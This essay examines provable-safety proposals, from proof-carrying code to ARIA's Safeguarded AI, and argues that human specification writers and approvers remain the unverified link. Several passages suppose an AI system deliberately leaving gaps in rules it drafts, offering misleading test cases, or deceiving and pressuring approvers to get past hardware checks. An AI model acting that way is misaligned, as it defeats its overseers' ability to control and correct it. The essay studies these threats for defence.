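# Human specification writers and approvers as the unverified link in provable safety

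## What proof-carrying code guarantees and what it leaves to people

Proof-carrying code is software that arrives with a machine-checkable proof that it satisfies a given specification, a statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. The receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the program, so the computer's owner need not trust whoever wrote the program. Necula and Lee developed the technique at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), for the fairly modest purpose of letting ordinary applications install small pieces of code in the kernel, the core of an operating system. A faulty program there can do a great deal of damage.

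In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending proof-carrying code to AI processors, drones, DNA synthesizers and other dangerous equipment, which would operate only with proofs of safety. They intended this as a defence against AI systems more intelligent than people, arguing that no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. But people would still decide which theorem needs proving, write the rules, approve exceptions and maintain the machinery that checks the proofs. An AI system that misled those people would not have to prove anything false to get around the safeguards. The value of the guarantee therefore depends partly on them, as the original technique already shows.

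### How the check works

The process starts with the receiver, which publishes a safety policy. In Necula and Lee's design the policy has three parts:

- a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula, such that the program is safe if the formula is true;
- the axioms and rules of inference that a proof of the formula may use;
- a precondition, which states what the receiver promises about the machine at the moment the program starts.

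Writing all this is the job of whoever designs the receiving system.

One of their examples is small enough to follow in full. A kernel keeps a table in which each user's process has an entry of two words, a tag and a data word. The process may install code in the kernel to work on its own entry. The code may read both words, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Before the code starts, the kernel puts the address of the entry in a register called r0. Each word takes up eight bytes, so the data word sits at r0 + 8, and the heart of the precondition is:

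readable(r0) and readable(r0 + 8) and (if tag ≠ 0, then writable(r0 + 8))

The code producer's program has seven instructions and adds one to the data word when the tag permits it. To get the formula, the procedure works backwards from the last instruction. Each load adds the condition that its address is readable, each store adds the condition that its address is writable, and each branch adds two cases, one for each way the program can go. The resulting formula is the claim that, whatever the registers and memory contain, if the precondition holds, the program reads only readable addresses and writes only writable ones.

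Here the claim follows almost directly from the precondition. The one step that needs care is proving that r0 + 8 − 8, the address the program uses to reach the tag, equals r0. This is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but on a processor whose sums wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, it is true only if r0 held a valid 64-bit value to begin with. Somebody had to think of that condition to include it in Necula and Lee's rule of inference.

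The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The receiver computes the formula again from the code that arrived, rather than relying on the producer's version, and checks that the proof establishes it. Tampering with the code in transit will very probably change the formula, so the proof will no longer match. If someone alters both the code and the proof so that the check still succeeds, the altered code also satisfies the safety policy. After this single check, the program runs at full speed without further supervision.

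In their main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters, small programs that decide whether each incoming network packet should go to an application. Their theorem prover, which they described as a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. Checking a proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Finding a proof takes much longer because it means searching through candidates whose number grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and for programs in general no algorithm can settle every case. Loops are particularly hard. When Necula and Lee tried a routine with a loop, they had to write by hand the invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop.

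The checker goes through a finished proof and confirms that each step follows by one of the permitted rules, which requires no search. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code, and they remarked that a programmer who distrusted it could easily write another. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a system for machine-checked mathematics, that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The technique is attractive for AI because an untrusted system can find the proof by any method, and a program short enough for a person to read can still reject every invalid one.

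The obvious alternative to a proof is a digital signature from someone reliable. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* called that scheme weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people occasionally make errors and may even act maliciously. He and Lee had already noted that an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one. With a proof, the receiver no longer has to trust the producer, but Necula was explicit that it must instead trust the implementation of the checker and the soundness of its own safety policy. In his main case study, on extensions to a programming language, that policy was to be written by the compiler's designer or another "trusted person" who knew the system's conventions. The receiver therefore still has to trust a person, but that person is now the author of the policy instead of the author of the program. This is a real gain because one policy can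 serve for thousands of programs.

In these early designs, software does the checking, and whoever controls the kernel can switch the check off. Tegmark and Omohundro would build it into hardware. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI systems, would be physically unable to execute code without an acceptable proof, a restriction they compare to a law of physics. For machines that act in the world, they propose what they call "provable contracts", secure hardware that permits an action only after checking it against a specification. If the hardware works as intended, nobody can bypass the check by running an unproven program. But the hardware enforces a badly written specification as strictly as a good one.

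### What an accepted proof establishes

Necula and Lee state their guarantee as a theorem about an abstract machine, a mathematical description of the processor with added safety tests. Before each memory access, the machine tests whether the policy permits it. If the test fails, the machine has no next step and is stuck. According to the theorem, if the formula for a program is provable, then the program never gets stuck when started in any state that satisfies the precondition. It either keeps running or finishes in a state that meets the policy's requirements for finishing. The real processor performs no such tests and doesn't need them, because the proof has shown that they would all succeed.

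The same form carries over to more ambitious uses. Let C be the code and S the specification. Let M be the world model, the mathematical description of the environment relative to which someone makes the proof. Let T be the trusted base, meaning everything that has to be right before a checked proof can be taken at face value: the checker, the logical rules, the hardware, the cryptographic keys and the process for updating any of these. Then:

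If the checker accepts C with its proof, and T is sound, then C satisfies S in M.

This is a conditional guarantee, one that holds only if certain assumptions outside the proof are true. Both T and M contain more human judgement than the formula suggests. In the case of T, the rules of inference are a good example. Necula wrote that he had chosen his axioms for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding to them as the need arose. Each addition was a decision that a certain statement is true of the machine, and a single false one can be enough to make unsafe programs provable. (Errors of roughly this kind did later turn up in real proof-carrying systems.)

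People also choose the abstract machine, M. Necula and Lee deliberately left the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of theirs. They argued that a complete description would be extremely complex and probably difficult to trust, and that packet filters did not need one. That seems reasonable for packet filters, but it means that a program that leaked a secret through its running time could pass the check, because the model does not include time. Adding time would close that gap but make the model longer and harder for people to verify.

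Getting from "C satisfies S in M" to "no harm follows" takes several further premises, and the checker examines none of them. S has to capture what its writers meant. M has to fit the world in the respects that matter. And nobody may have wrongly granted an exception, an authorised departure from a rule that the hardware would otherwise enforce. Written in the same way as before:

If the code satisfies its specification in the model, the specification captures what its writers meant, the model fits the world, and no one wrongly granted an exception, then no harm of the kind the specification was meant to prevent will follow.

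A proof can cover some of this. For example, it could show that S follows from a broader and more obviously sensible rule. People would then have to judge whether the broader rule captures what was meant, so this is progress only if that rule is easier to judge than S.

### A drug pump with a limit of 50 units

Suppose a hospital pump gives patients a sedative, and its chip runs code only if the code comes with a proof that no dose exceeds 50 units. The specification is that dᵢ ≤ 50 for every i, where dᵢ is the i-th dose the pump gives.

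A nurse requests 100 units. The program gives 50, waits a few seconds and gives another 50. Its proof is valid because each dose is within the limit, but the patient has received 100 units. The specification writer, who decides what the formal rules say, had meant that no patient should get more than 50 units in any four hours. A rule that expresses this caps the total dose over every four-hour period. Unlike the per-dose limit, it needs a clock in the world model. Both rules are also based on the assumption that one unit commanded is one unit in the patient. If a pharmacist loads the pump with a double-strength solution, that assumption is false, even though the code and the rule haven't changed.

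Suppose the writer corrects the rule. Doctors then object that some emergencies call for more than 50 units, so the writer adds an override. The specification now requires either that the four-hour total be at most 50 units or that the dose command carry a supervisor's valid signature. One night a supervisor signs for 200 units and the pump delivers them. The new program's proof is also valid, but it establishes only that the pump never exceeds the limit without a valid signature.

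The supervisor here is an approver, a person whose consent lets a specification take effect, change or be set aside. The formula does not cover whether this patient needed 200 units. The override has the same weakness as signed code, because a supervisor can sign for a fatal dose as easily as for a life-saving one. The hospital could remove this weakness by removing the override, but then the pump could not give the larger dose to a patient who will die without it.

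Later, the people who maintain the trusted base sign an update to the proof checker, and the pump installs it. The update adds the arithmetic rule that if a + b is at most 50, then b is at most 50. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers from zero upwards, but suppose the pump stores its numbers in a form that returns to 0 after 255. A patient has had 10 units and a request comes in for 250. The sum should be 260, but the pump computes 4, which is less than 50. A program that relies on this test will give the 250 units without a signature, and the new checker will accept a "proof" that the program is safe.

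The earlier program's proof is still valid, but acceptance no longer guarantees that a proof is valid, because the condition "T is sound" has failed. In the first two cases the trusted base was sound, and the problem was in the specification or the use of an exception.

In a small hospital one person might fill all three roles, and in a large system a committee might fill each one. The roles can also shift. Necula and Lee considered letting the code's producer propose a new safety policy while the system is running. The receiver would adopt the policy if it could determine that the policy implied "some basic notion of safety". For the pump, the software supplier would draft the dosing rule that its own software must obey. Much would then depend on the basic notion of safety, which somebody has to write, and on anyone whose consent the hospital requires before the new rule takes effect.

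### Honest mistakes and induced ones

Each of the pump's failures could be accidental or deliberate. The specification writer may have overlooked repeated doses. Or the writer may have asked an AI system to draft the rule, and the system may have left the gap deliberately to let the larger dose through, then supplied twenty test cases that made the rule look sound but never included a second dose. The supervisor may have misread the patient's chart at four in the morning, or someone may have falsified it. The maintainers may have forgotten how the pump stores its numbers, or they may have accepted a seemingly helpful contribution from an outsider who knew this and meant to exploit it.

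People make honest mistakes, without any adversary's involvement, when they are tired, careless or ignorant of something relevant. An adversary can also induce a mistake that serves its purposes by controlling what a person sees or believes. The person is equally sincere in both cases, and the resulting formula or signature can be identical. An approver who takes a bribe or gives in to blackmail fits neither description, because they are not mistaken about anything, but the proof is just as valid.

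Most of the usual precautions work much better against mistakes than against deception. If three reviewers each have a one in ten chance of missing a certain flaw in a specification, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if all three rely on the same doctored test report, one deception can mislead them all, and the chance may stay close to one in ten. An adversary can also keep trying. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%.

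A hospital that makes an honest mistake in its rule about repeated doses will probably find out when a patient is unusually drowsy, and it can then correct the rule. An adversary who plants a mistake has good reason to choose one that stays hidden until it is worth exploiting. Even an honest mistake can become dangerous if a system is searching for any provable program that delivers 100 units. Programmers who just want the pump to work might never write code that exploits the mistake about repeated doses, but the system will find such code quickly.

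A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion. Such a system could deceive specification writers and supervisors into making mistakes far more often, since the rate of these mistakes depends on how good the system is at deceiving people compared with how good people are at noticing. Honest mistakes from forgetfulness or fatigue need not become more common. Sound proof checking would also push the system toward deceiving people. If it cannot prove a false theorem or run code without a proof, it can still exploit flaws in the hardware, gaps in the specification or the world model, and the people who can change any of these.

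Tegmark and Omohundro expect that AI systems with general human-level abilities will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that giving small groups too much power makes those groups targets. They also warn that an adversary can easily change what people believe and can fake or tamper with the evidence people use. They therefore argue for relying on proof instead of on people's confidence that a system is safe. This is a persuasive argument for checking code, but they also want people to keep writing the specifications, with help from advanced AI to make sure that nothing desirable is missing. Those people would still rely on their beliefs about what the rules mean and on evidence that the rules are complete, some of which would come from the AI.

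## The case that proven rules bind even a superintelligence

Most defences get weaker as the attacker gets cleverer. A better hacker finds more bugs, and a better liar fools more guards. Tegmark and Omohundro want a defence that does not weaken in this way, and they think mathematical proof is the only candidate. In outline, their argument is:

1. A sound proof checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, whoever wrote the proof.
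2. Secure hardware carries out an action only if the checker accepts a proof that the action meets the specification.
3. So every action the hardware carries out meets the specification.

If the premises hold, the conclusion applies to any AI system, regardless of its intelligence or goals. A superintelligence could find proofs that no person ever would, but a sound proof system allows proofs only of true statements.

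It also means that nobody has to understand the AI. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2023 interview *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro said the aim is to limit what AI systems do, not what they think. He contrasted this with alignment, which tries to make AI systems share human values. He thinks alignment is worthwhile but would not rely on it, partly because people can remove the safety training from any model whose files are public. He said someone had recently done this to one of Meta's models in a day for $800.

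The 2023 paper applies the idea to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it by drone. Under the proposal, the design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for people. The data centre's processors would not run an uncertified program, the DNA synthesizer would not operate and the drones would not fly. If one check failed, the others could still stop the attack, unless they all relied on the same bad definition of "safe for people".

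### Provable contracts and the rules for changing them

Provable contracts do the checking in step 2. They generalise smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make a payment when certain conditions hold. A smart contract must specify what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract only has to state the constraints. In Omohundro's 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, whoever proposes an action must attach a proof that it meets the constraints.

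For example, a DNA synthesizer's contract might allow an order only if a licensed laboratory has signed it and the sequence contains nothing on a list of dangerous sequences. An AI system would have to submit the sequence, the signature and a proof that the sequence contains nothing on the list. If someone drilled into the casing, sensors would detect it and the chip would erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker could disable the machine this way.

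Lists like this go out of date, so somebody must be able to change the contract. A provable meta-contract is secure hardware that governs how provable contracts are created and changed. It might contain a precise voting procedure for updates, or a requirement that contracts obey local law. At the highest level, it might contain basic human values that every contract has to satisfy. Call such a top-level rule V, and suppose someone proposes replacing the specification S with S′. The meta-contract might accept the change only if:

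at least k of the n approvers have signed S′, and there is a valid proof that S′ implies V.

Here k is the quorum, the number of approvers who must consent. The proof requirement is stronger than the vote, because even n corrupt approvers cannot get S′ accepted if it conflicts with V. But it protects only what V covers. If V doesn't mention a newly discovered pathogen, an AI system could persuade the approvers to leave the pathogen off the list, and the proof would still succeed. Somebody also has to write V, and Tegmark and Omohundro leave open which principles people can state precisely enough to include in it.

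They compare the resulting system to drug approval. Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it has to convince government-appointed experts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug meets certain safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI system would likewise have to prove that it met standards agreed by society, but enforcement would be automatic, because powerful hardware would not run the system without the proof. They expect this requirement to make AI companies invest heavily in safety, just as drug companies invest heavily in trials because they cannot sell drugs without them.

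The comparison with clinical trials slightly overstates what proofs can show, because a trial can reveal a side effect that nobody thought to ask about, while a proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. People also still set the standards, even when enforcement is automated. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this weakness and observe that corporations have become increasingly good at regulatory capture, or bending regulators to their own interests. They write that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build a superintelligence can capture its government.

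### Taking people out of the loop

Tegmark and Omohundro's main example of human weakness is nuclear launch. Military personnel carry out rules from complex classified manuals, so an AI system that could manipulate those personnel could cause a catastrophe. Tegmark and Omohundro don't want to give AI the power to launch either, and instead propose secure hardware with precisely specified conditions for each possible action.

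Omohundro has kept to this view. In his 2025 essay, he criticises the G7 and other groups for proposing to keep "humans in the loop". He adds that people think too slowly and take in too little information to control such systems anyway. He prefers "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people set the rules in advance and technology enforces them.

Replacing a guard's case-by-case decisions with a proven rule would help in many cases. A guard who decides 1,000 times a year whether to open a door gives an adversary 1,000 chances to deceive him, often when he is tired or in a hurry. A committee that spends six months writing one rule for the door gives the adversary far fewer. But the adversary gains much more by deceiving the committee, because a flaw in the rule affects every door that uses it until somebody notices.

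As an example of poor security, Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. They also say that it is quite easy to write a formal specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a missile lock proven to meet such a specification would still have opened for eight zeros, because that was the valid credential. To prevent this, the specification writer would have had to think of requiring a code that is hard to guess.

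### What the completeness theorem supports

The paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area. The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement can't be proved from the axioms, some structure satisfies them and makes the statement false.

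Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. They rely here on the fact that even the largest computers have finitely many states. Without this, the structure that makes the statement false might be an exotic one that resembles no real machine. With finitely many states and a complete description of how the machine moves between them, a proof can simply go through every state the machine can reach. If the property holds in all of them, the list is the proof. If it fails in one, the path to that state is the violation. So, for a fully described finite machine M and a property S:

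either there is a proof that S holds in M, or there is a sequence of steps in M that violates S.

This is correct, and it is a good reason not to rely on an adversary missing a flaw. But in practice, a chip with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A designer who fails to find a proof can't infer that the machine is unsafe. A proof also rules out only the violations that M can describe, so it doesn't cover those that depend on something physical that M leaves out, such as heat.

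The theorem takes S as given, which is the more important point for the people who write specifications. For the hospital pump that gave two 50-unit doses a few seconds apart, there is a proof for the limit on each dose. There is none for the limit on the four-hour total, which the two doses violate. If the hospital includes the four-hour limit in S, the completeness theorem guarantees that either a proof or a violation exists. If S covers only single doses, the hospital gets a valid proof and no sign that the four-hour limit is missing.

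The same argument gives a reason to remove human discretion. If the model of the pump includes a supervisor who might sign anything, some sequence of steps ends in a dose of 200 units, so nobody can prove that no patient ever gets more than 50. The hospital could remove the override or assume in the model that the supervisor signs only when a larger dose is justified. But a proof based on that assumption doesn't protect patients if an AI system can deceive the supervisor.

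### Help with the specification as a channel of influence

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of making proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the algorithms, creating the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People would write the specification with AI's help, and they would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

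If an AI system supplies a bad proof, the checker rejects it. But if a specification writer asks the system what the specification is missing and it answers "nothing", the checker can't test that answer. Doing so would require a complete formal statement of what people want, and a writer who had one wouldn't need the system's help. A system could deliberately preserve a particular gap without proving anything false. It could point out forty other real gaps that were of no use to it, and the writers would probably trust it more as a result. It could also influence them through the examples it chose or the way it explained a formula.

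Omohundro expects AI to do much of this work. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said it would be critical in helping people work out what they want and which risks to avoid. In the 2025 essay, he calls AGI tools for creating contracts "essential". He relies heavily on autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal language, and reports that the formal version is 4 to 10 times as long as the original. At that rate, a 50-page safety manual would become 200 to 500 pages, and many of the people responsible for it would presumably need an AI system to explain the result.

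One possible reply is to let AI systems suggest only additional prohibitions. If the hardware already enforces S and an AI system suggests a further condition R, the hardware would then enforce "S and R". Anything that satisfies both also satisfies S, so bad advice could make a machine less useful but could not permit anything that S forbids. The AI system could still leave gaps in S unmentioned, and if the prohibitions became too strict, people would ask for exceptions.

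Tegmark and Omohundro could also have AI systems attack one another's drafts. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, suggest adversarial processes that continually generate and refine specifications. A gap is easy to demonstrate once found. The program that gives 50 units twice is short, obeys the per-dose rule and is obviously dangerous, so the hospital doesn't need to trust the system that reported it. But if the systems report nothing, the specification may still have gaps. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about testing an AI system, which they say can prove the presence of problems but not their absence.

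I think is not how they would put it, but their best reply is probably to start with modest rules.

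## The case for a conditional guarantee resting on specifications that people audit

The year after Tegmark and Omohundro published their proposal, they and fifteen other researchers put forward a more cautious one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper claims that people can know how safe an AI system is if certain written assumptions hold, and that outsiders should be able to read and dispute those assumptions. It does not claim that a proof makes a system safe without qualification. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers to have warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

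"Guaranteed safe AI" is their name for a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which works out whether the AI system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may produce a full proof, but they also accept an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The guarantee then has the form:

In the world model M, the probability that the system violates the specification S is at most p.

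A verifier can calculate p, but it can't determine whether p is low enough. According to the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". For the hospital pump, patients, doctors and regulators might agree to accept at most one serious overdose in ten million doses. But "ideally" leaves room for the manufacturer to choose the number alone, which wouldn't change the mathematics.

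### Why stating the assumptions is a merit

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is their reply to the obvious objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. A manufacturer that tests a pump on 10,000 patients and concludes that it is safe for everyone else has assumed that other patients resemble the first 10,000, but it may never have said so. To build a world model, the manufacturer would have to state how patients react to the sedative, and a doctor who treats children could then point out that the figures are wrong for them. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues think their approach makes democratic oversight easier.

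It's a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it does little about assumptions people don't notice they're making. For example, a model with no pharmacist could easily omit the assumption that one unit commanded means one unit reaches the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs, so that a trustworthy backup controller can take over if observations disagree with the world model. This helps with errors in the model much more than with errors in the specification. The model might predict that a patient on 50 units will keep breathing normally, and a sensor can show that the prediction is false. The specification is a rule allowing 50 units per dose, which no sensor reading can contradict, so a person has to notice that the rule permits something nobody wanted.

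### A model that may be wrong at every step

A world model can include an estimate of its own unreliability. In the simplest example that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the system has to satisfy the specification for n steps, and the model may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the model, people should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least:

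(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of a model error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε, then the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Whenever the model is right at all n steps, what the verifier proved about it is also true of the world.

Suppose the pump's model assumes a standard solution, and the pharmacist loads the wrong strength at most once in every 1,000 doses, so that ε = 0.001. The hospital can then be about 90% confident that no one will be overdosed over 100 doses, about 37% confident over 1,000, and less than 0.005% confident over 10,000. To be 99% confident over 1,000 doses, it would need to reduce ε to about one in 100,000. These confidence levels are minimums, because many errors, such as loading a half-strength solution, make the model wrong without causing an overdose.

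Choosing ε is much harder when a capable system is picking the steps. A model might be right about 999 ordinary situations in every 1,000, but a plan that depends on the remaining one will hit the error every time. Even without intending to exploit the error, a system that searches millions of plans for the one that does best in the model may well pick one that does well only because the model is wrong. So ε has to hold for the situations the system will bring about, which may be quite unlike those in which people tested the model.

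The formula also takes the specification for granted. Let δ be the probability that the specification fails to capture what its writers meant. Then the probability that the system does what they meant for all n steps is at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ − δ

This comes to about 89% when ε is one in 100,000, n is 1,000 and δ is 10%. Running the pump for only 100 doses raises the first term from 99% to 99.9%, but δ is still 10%. A hospital can estimate ε by counting wrongly filled syringes. Estimating δ for a rule against catastrophe is much harder, because nobody can test the rule on hundreds of catastrophes and count how many it misses.

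### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues place the ways of producing a specification on a scale from 0 to 7. Here is each level with an illustration for the pump:

| Level | Specification | For the hospital pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The pump gives whatever dose its software chooses |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference | Nurses watch the pump and say whether it seems safe |
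| 2 | A rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | "Don't give too much" |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | At most 50 units in any four hours |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts | No sedative unless a trained network classifies the patient as "in distress" |
| 5 | Parts that AI drafts and people audit, without exception | AI drafts definitions of "dose", "emergency" and "consent", and staff check them all |
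| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | The pump never harms a patient, with a full formal definition of harm |
| 7 | A complete statement of everything people might want in every context | The pump does whatever is best, all things considered |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed. Level 7 would be the safest but is probably unattainable. Level 3 covers the modest rules that Tegmark and Omohundro could start with, and Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend starting there. Their examples include AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

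Level 5 is the most important for advanced AI, because people probably can't write enough rules by hand and may not want to trust rules they haven't read. If people understand every part of the specification, it doesn't matter whether an honest or a dishonest system drafted it.

But understanding every part may not be enough. Suppose an AI system drafts three rules for the pump. Under the first, a course of treatment ends when a nurse changes the syringe. The second limits the dose to 50 units per course, and the third allows nurses to change the syringe at any time. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and a busy auditor might approve all three, but together they permit 50 units per syringe with no limit on the number of syringes. Auditors therefore also have to check how the parts work together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

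To help the auditors, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. For example, if one candidate limits the dose per course and the other limits it per four hours, a system could report that giving two syringes in ten minutes would satisfy the first and violate the second. This method would not reveal a flaw that both candidates share.

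Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. People can often find a measurable substitute that matches their judgements in ordinary situations, but it may stop matching them once a powerful system starts optimising for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable. They add that the problem isn't unique to their approach, since most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That comparison is fair, but the other approaches mostly don't offer a guarantee.

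### Auditing the specification instead of the plan

The argument so far does not cover a system that tries to mislead the auditors. Dalrymple (2023) addresses this problem in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, under the heading "Superintelligence can fool human supervisors". He proposes that supervisors audit the specification rather than judge the superintelligence's plans, and that a formally verified checker confirm that a plan satisfies the specification.

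One of his reasons is that he expects requirements and scientific principles to be far simpler than a superintelligence's plan, which is likely to be too complex for any team to understand. For supplying clean water, one of the tasks he has in mind, the plan might contain millions of instructions for valves and pumps, while a requirement that the water contain less than a certain amount of lead fits on one line and applies to every possible plan.

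The specification also has to rule out other things a plan might do, such as draining a river that a town downstream depends on, and every prohibition makes it longer. Dalrymple would keep it manageable by specifying only the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a handful of limited tasks, instead of everything people value. He admits that even the absence of catastrophe is hard to specify, especially the links between the concept and the physical processes by which an AI system could cause one. A formal definition of catastrophe would not be short, so the specification could be much shorter than the plan and still be too long for people to audit well.

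Dalrymple's other argument is about incentives. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding outputs that people approve of. A system trained this way gets the same reward for misleading the judges as for satisfying them, so it may learn to mislead them even if nobody wanted it to. Under his proposal, the system's score would come from the formal specification, so it would gain nothing by making a plan look good to people. People would still look at the simulated consequences of plans, but only to spot safety properties they had forgotten to include in the specification.

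This is a substantial improvement because it removes the usual cause of deception, but other causes remain. A system that already had goals of its own could benefit from a weak specification however its designers scored it. Human reactions also still have some influence on which plan succeeds. Suppose people review the simulated results of 200 plans, one after another, and add a prohibition whenever they see something alarming. The plan that finally passes is one in which they saw nothing alarming, but it may be harmless or its harm may be hard to see. This process favors results that look harmless, as training on millions of human ratings does, but the pressure is far weaker.

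### Persuasion as a catastrophe

A commenter on Dalrymple's post raised AI-powered propaganda that leaves everyone "effectively insane" as a catastrophe that seemed especially hard to specify. A specification forbidding it would have to distinguish arguments that mislead people from arguments that help them see something true. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this without first specifying human values or settling how to reason correctly about philosophical questions, and saw nothing in Dalrymple's proposal that avoided the problem.

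Dalrymple replied that under his proposal the only argument people would accept from a superintelligence is that its plan satisfies the specification in the model. That argument contains no claims about what people ought to want. People should debate that before or while drafting the specification, with help from AI assistants that are "not smarter-than-human". He allowed that somebody could misuse the system by building a detailed model of how human brains respond to language, in which case the plan would probably include persuasion. Otherwise he expected other features of the design, such as treating people's behaviour as unpredictable, to steer the search away from propaganda. The commenter then asked how a system could be free to do everything its task required, with each action having countless side effects on people, and yet not be free to influence what they believe.

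Dalrymple's reply answers the worry about a superintelligence arguing its case to the supervisors, because a proof checker can't be persuaded. But his reply moves the difficult questions to the drafting of the specifications, and that works only if two further things are true.

Assistants no smarter than people would have to help write rules that hold up when a much more capable system searches them for gaps. Dalrymple's side has some support, because many assistants could work on the same draft for the equivalent of thousands of years, and it may be easier to write a sound prohibition than to find a way around one. But if a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by a mechanism that no human-level researcher would think of, however long they worked, the drafters could forbid it only in general terms. The assistants might also be dishonest, since human-level ability is enough to deceive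 people.

The drafters also have to be free from the influence of stronger systems. Even if a superintelligence is kept out of the meeting, it could affect their thinking through a scientific paper, a news story, or an assistant whose training data it had helped to write. They might avoid all of these while drafting the first specification, but after that, a superintelligence's plan would be changing the world in which they lived and drafted the next version. Another commenter, broadly defending Dalrymple, thought that limiting how long each plan runs would reduce its effect on people's values, but that some effect was inevitable.

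Keeping the drafters isolated also depends on who else has powerful AI. Dalrymple assumed in the 2023 post that governments would limit access to the computing power needed for dangerous systems. If anyone can run a highly persuasive model, the drafters will encounter its output like everyone else.

### Who writes the specifications in ARIA's programme

Dalrymple had the chance to turn this into a research programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, launched Safeguarded AI with him as director and £59 million of backing. In the original programme thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with quantitative evidence that it met its specification. He divided the work of specification among several groups:

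- Near-human-level AI systems would translate between ordinary and formal language and help scientists and engineers describe the environment and the safety requirements.
- Experts in the field concerned, such as electricity grids, would supervise the drafting, and teams of people would audit the resulting models.
- Software developers would build the tools with which people could state their goals, examine the models and write new specifications when the old ones fell short.
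- Two to four teams of social scientists would design ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks and specifications and to decide whether a system should go into use.

A specification in this programme might limit the probability that the AI system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. People would have to choose the limit and agree on what counts as an injury. Dalrymple recognised that making AI obey whatever specification it receives is dangerous, because the specification may not take proper account of everyone it affects. He included the social scientists to reduce this risk. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asked their teams to help make the systems governable through "representative processes of collective deliberation and decision making".

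The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed, because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to fund. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy and supply chains and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

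In *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann redirects the £18 million intended for machine learning to mathematical tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. She thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Human auditors matter more in the new version. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people then have to understand and audit carefully. She wants tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and awkward cases, so that a small team can oversee many more agents. Her thesis keeps the work on public deliberation and sets a high standard for it, which is that specifications should be close to what the people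 affected would endorse on reflection.

Unlike Dalrymple in 2023, she does not limit the drafting assistants to human-level ability. She says the agents should be useful without blind trust, but how useful will depend on how well aligned and reliable they turn out to be. She lists as an open question whether it's safe to assume the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This matters most for specifications, because no proof checker will catch an awkward case that the agents leave out.

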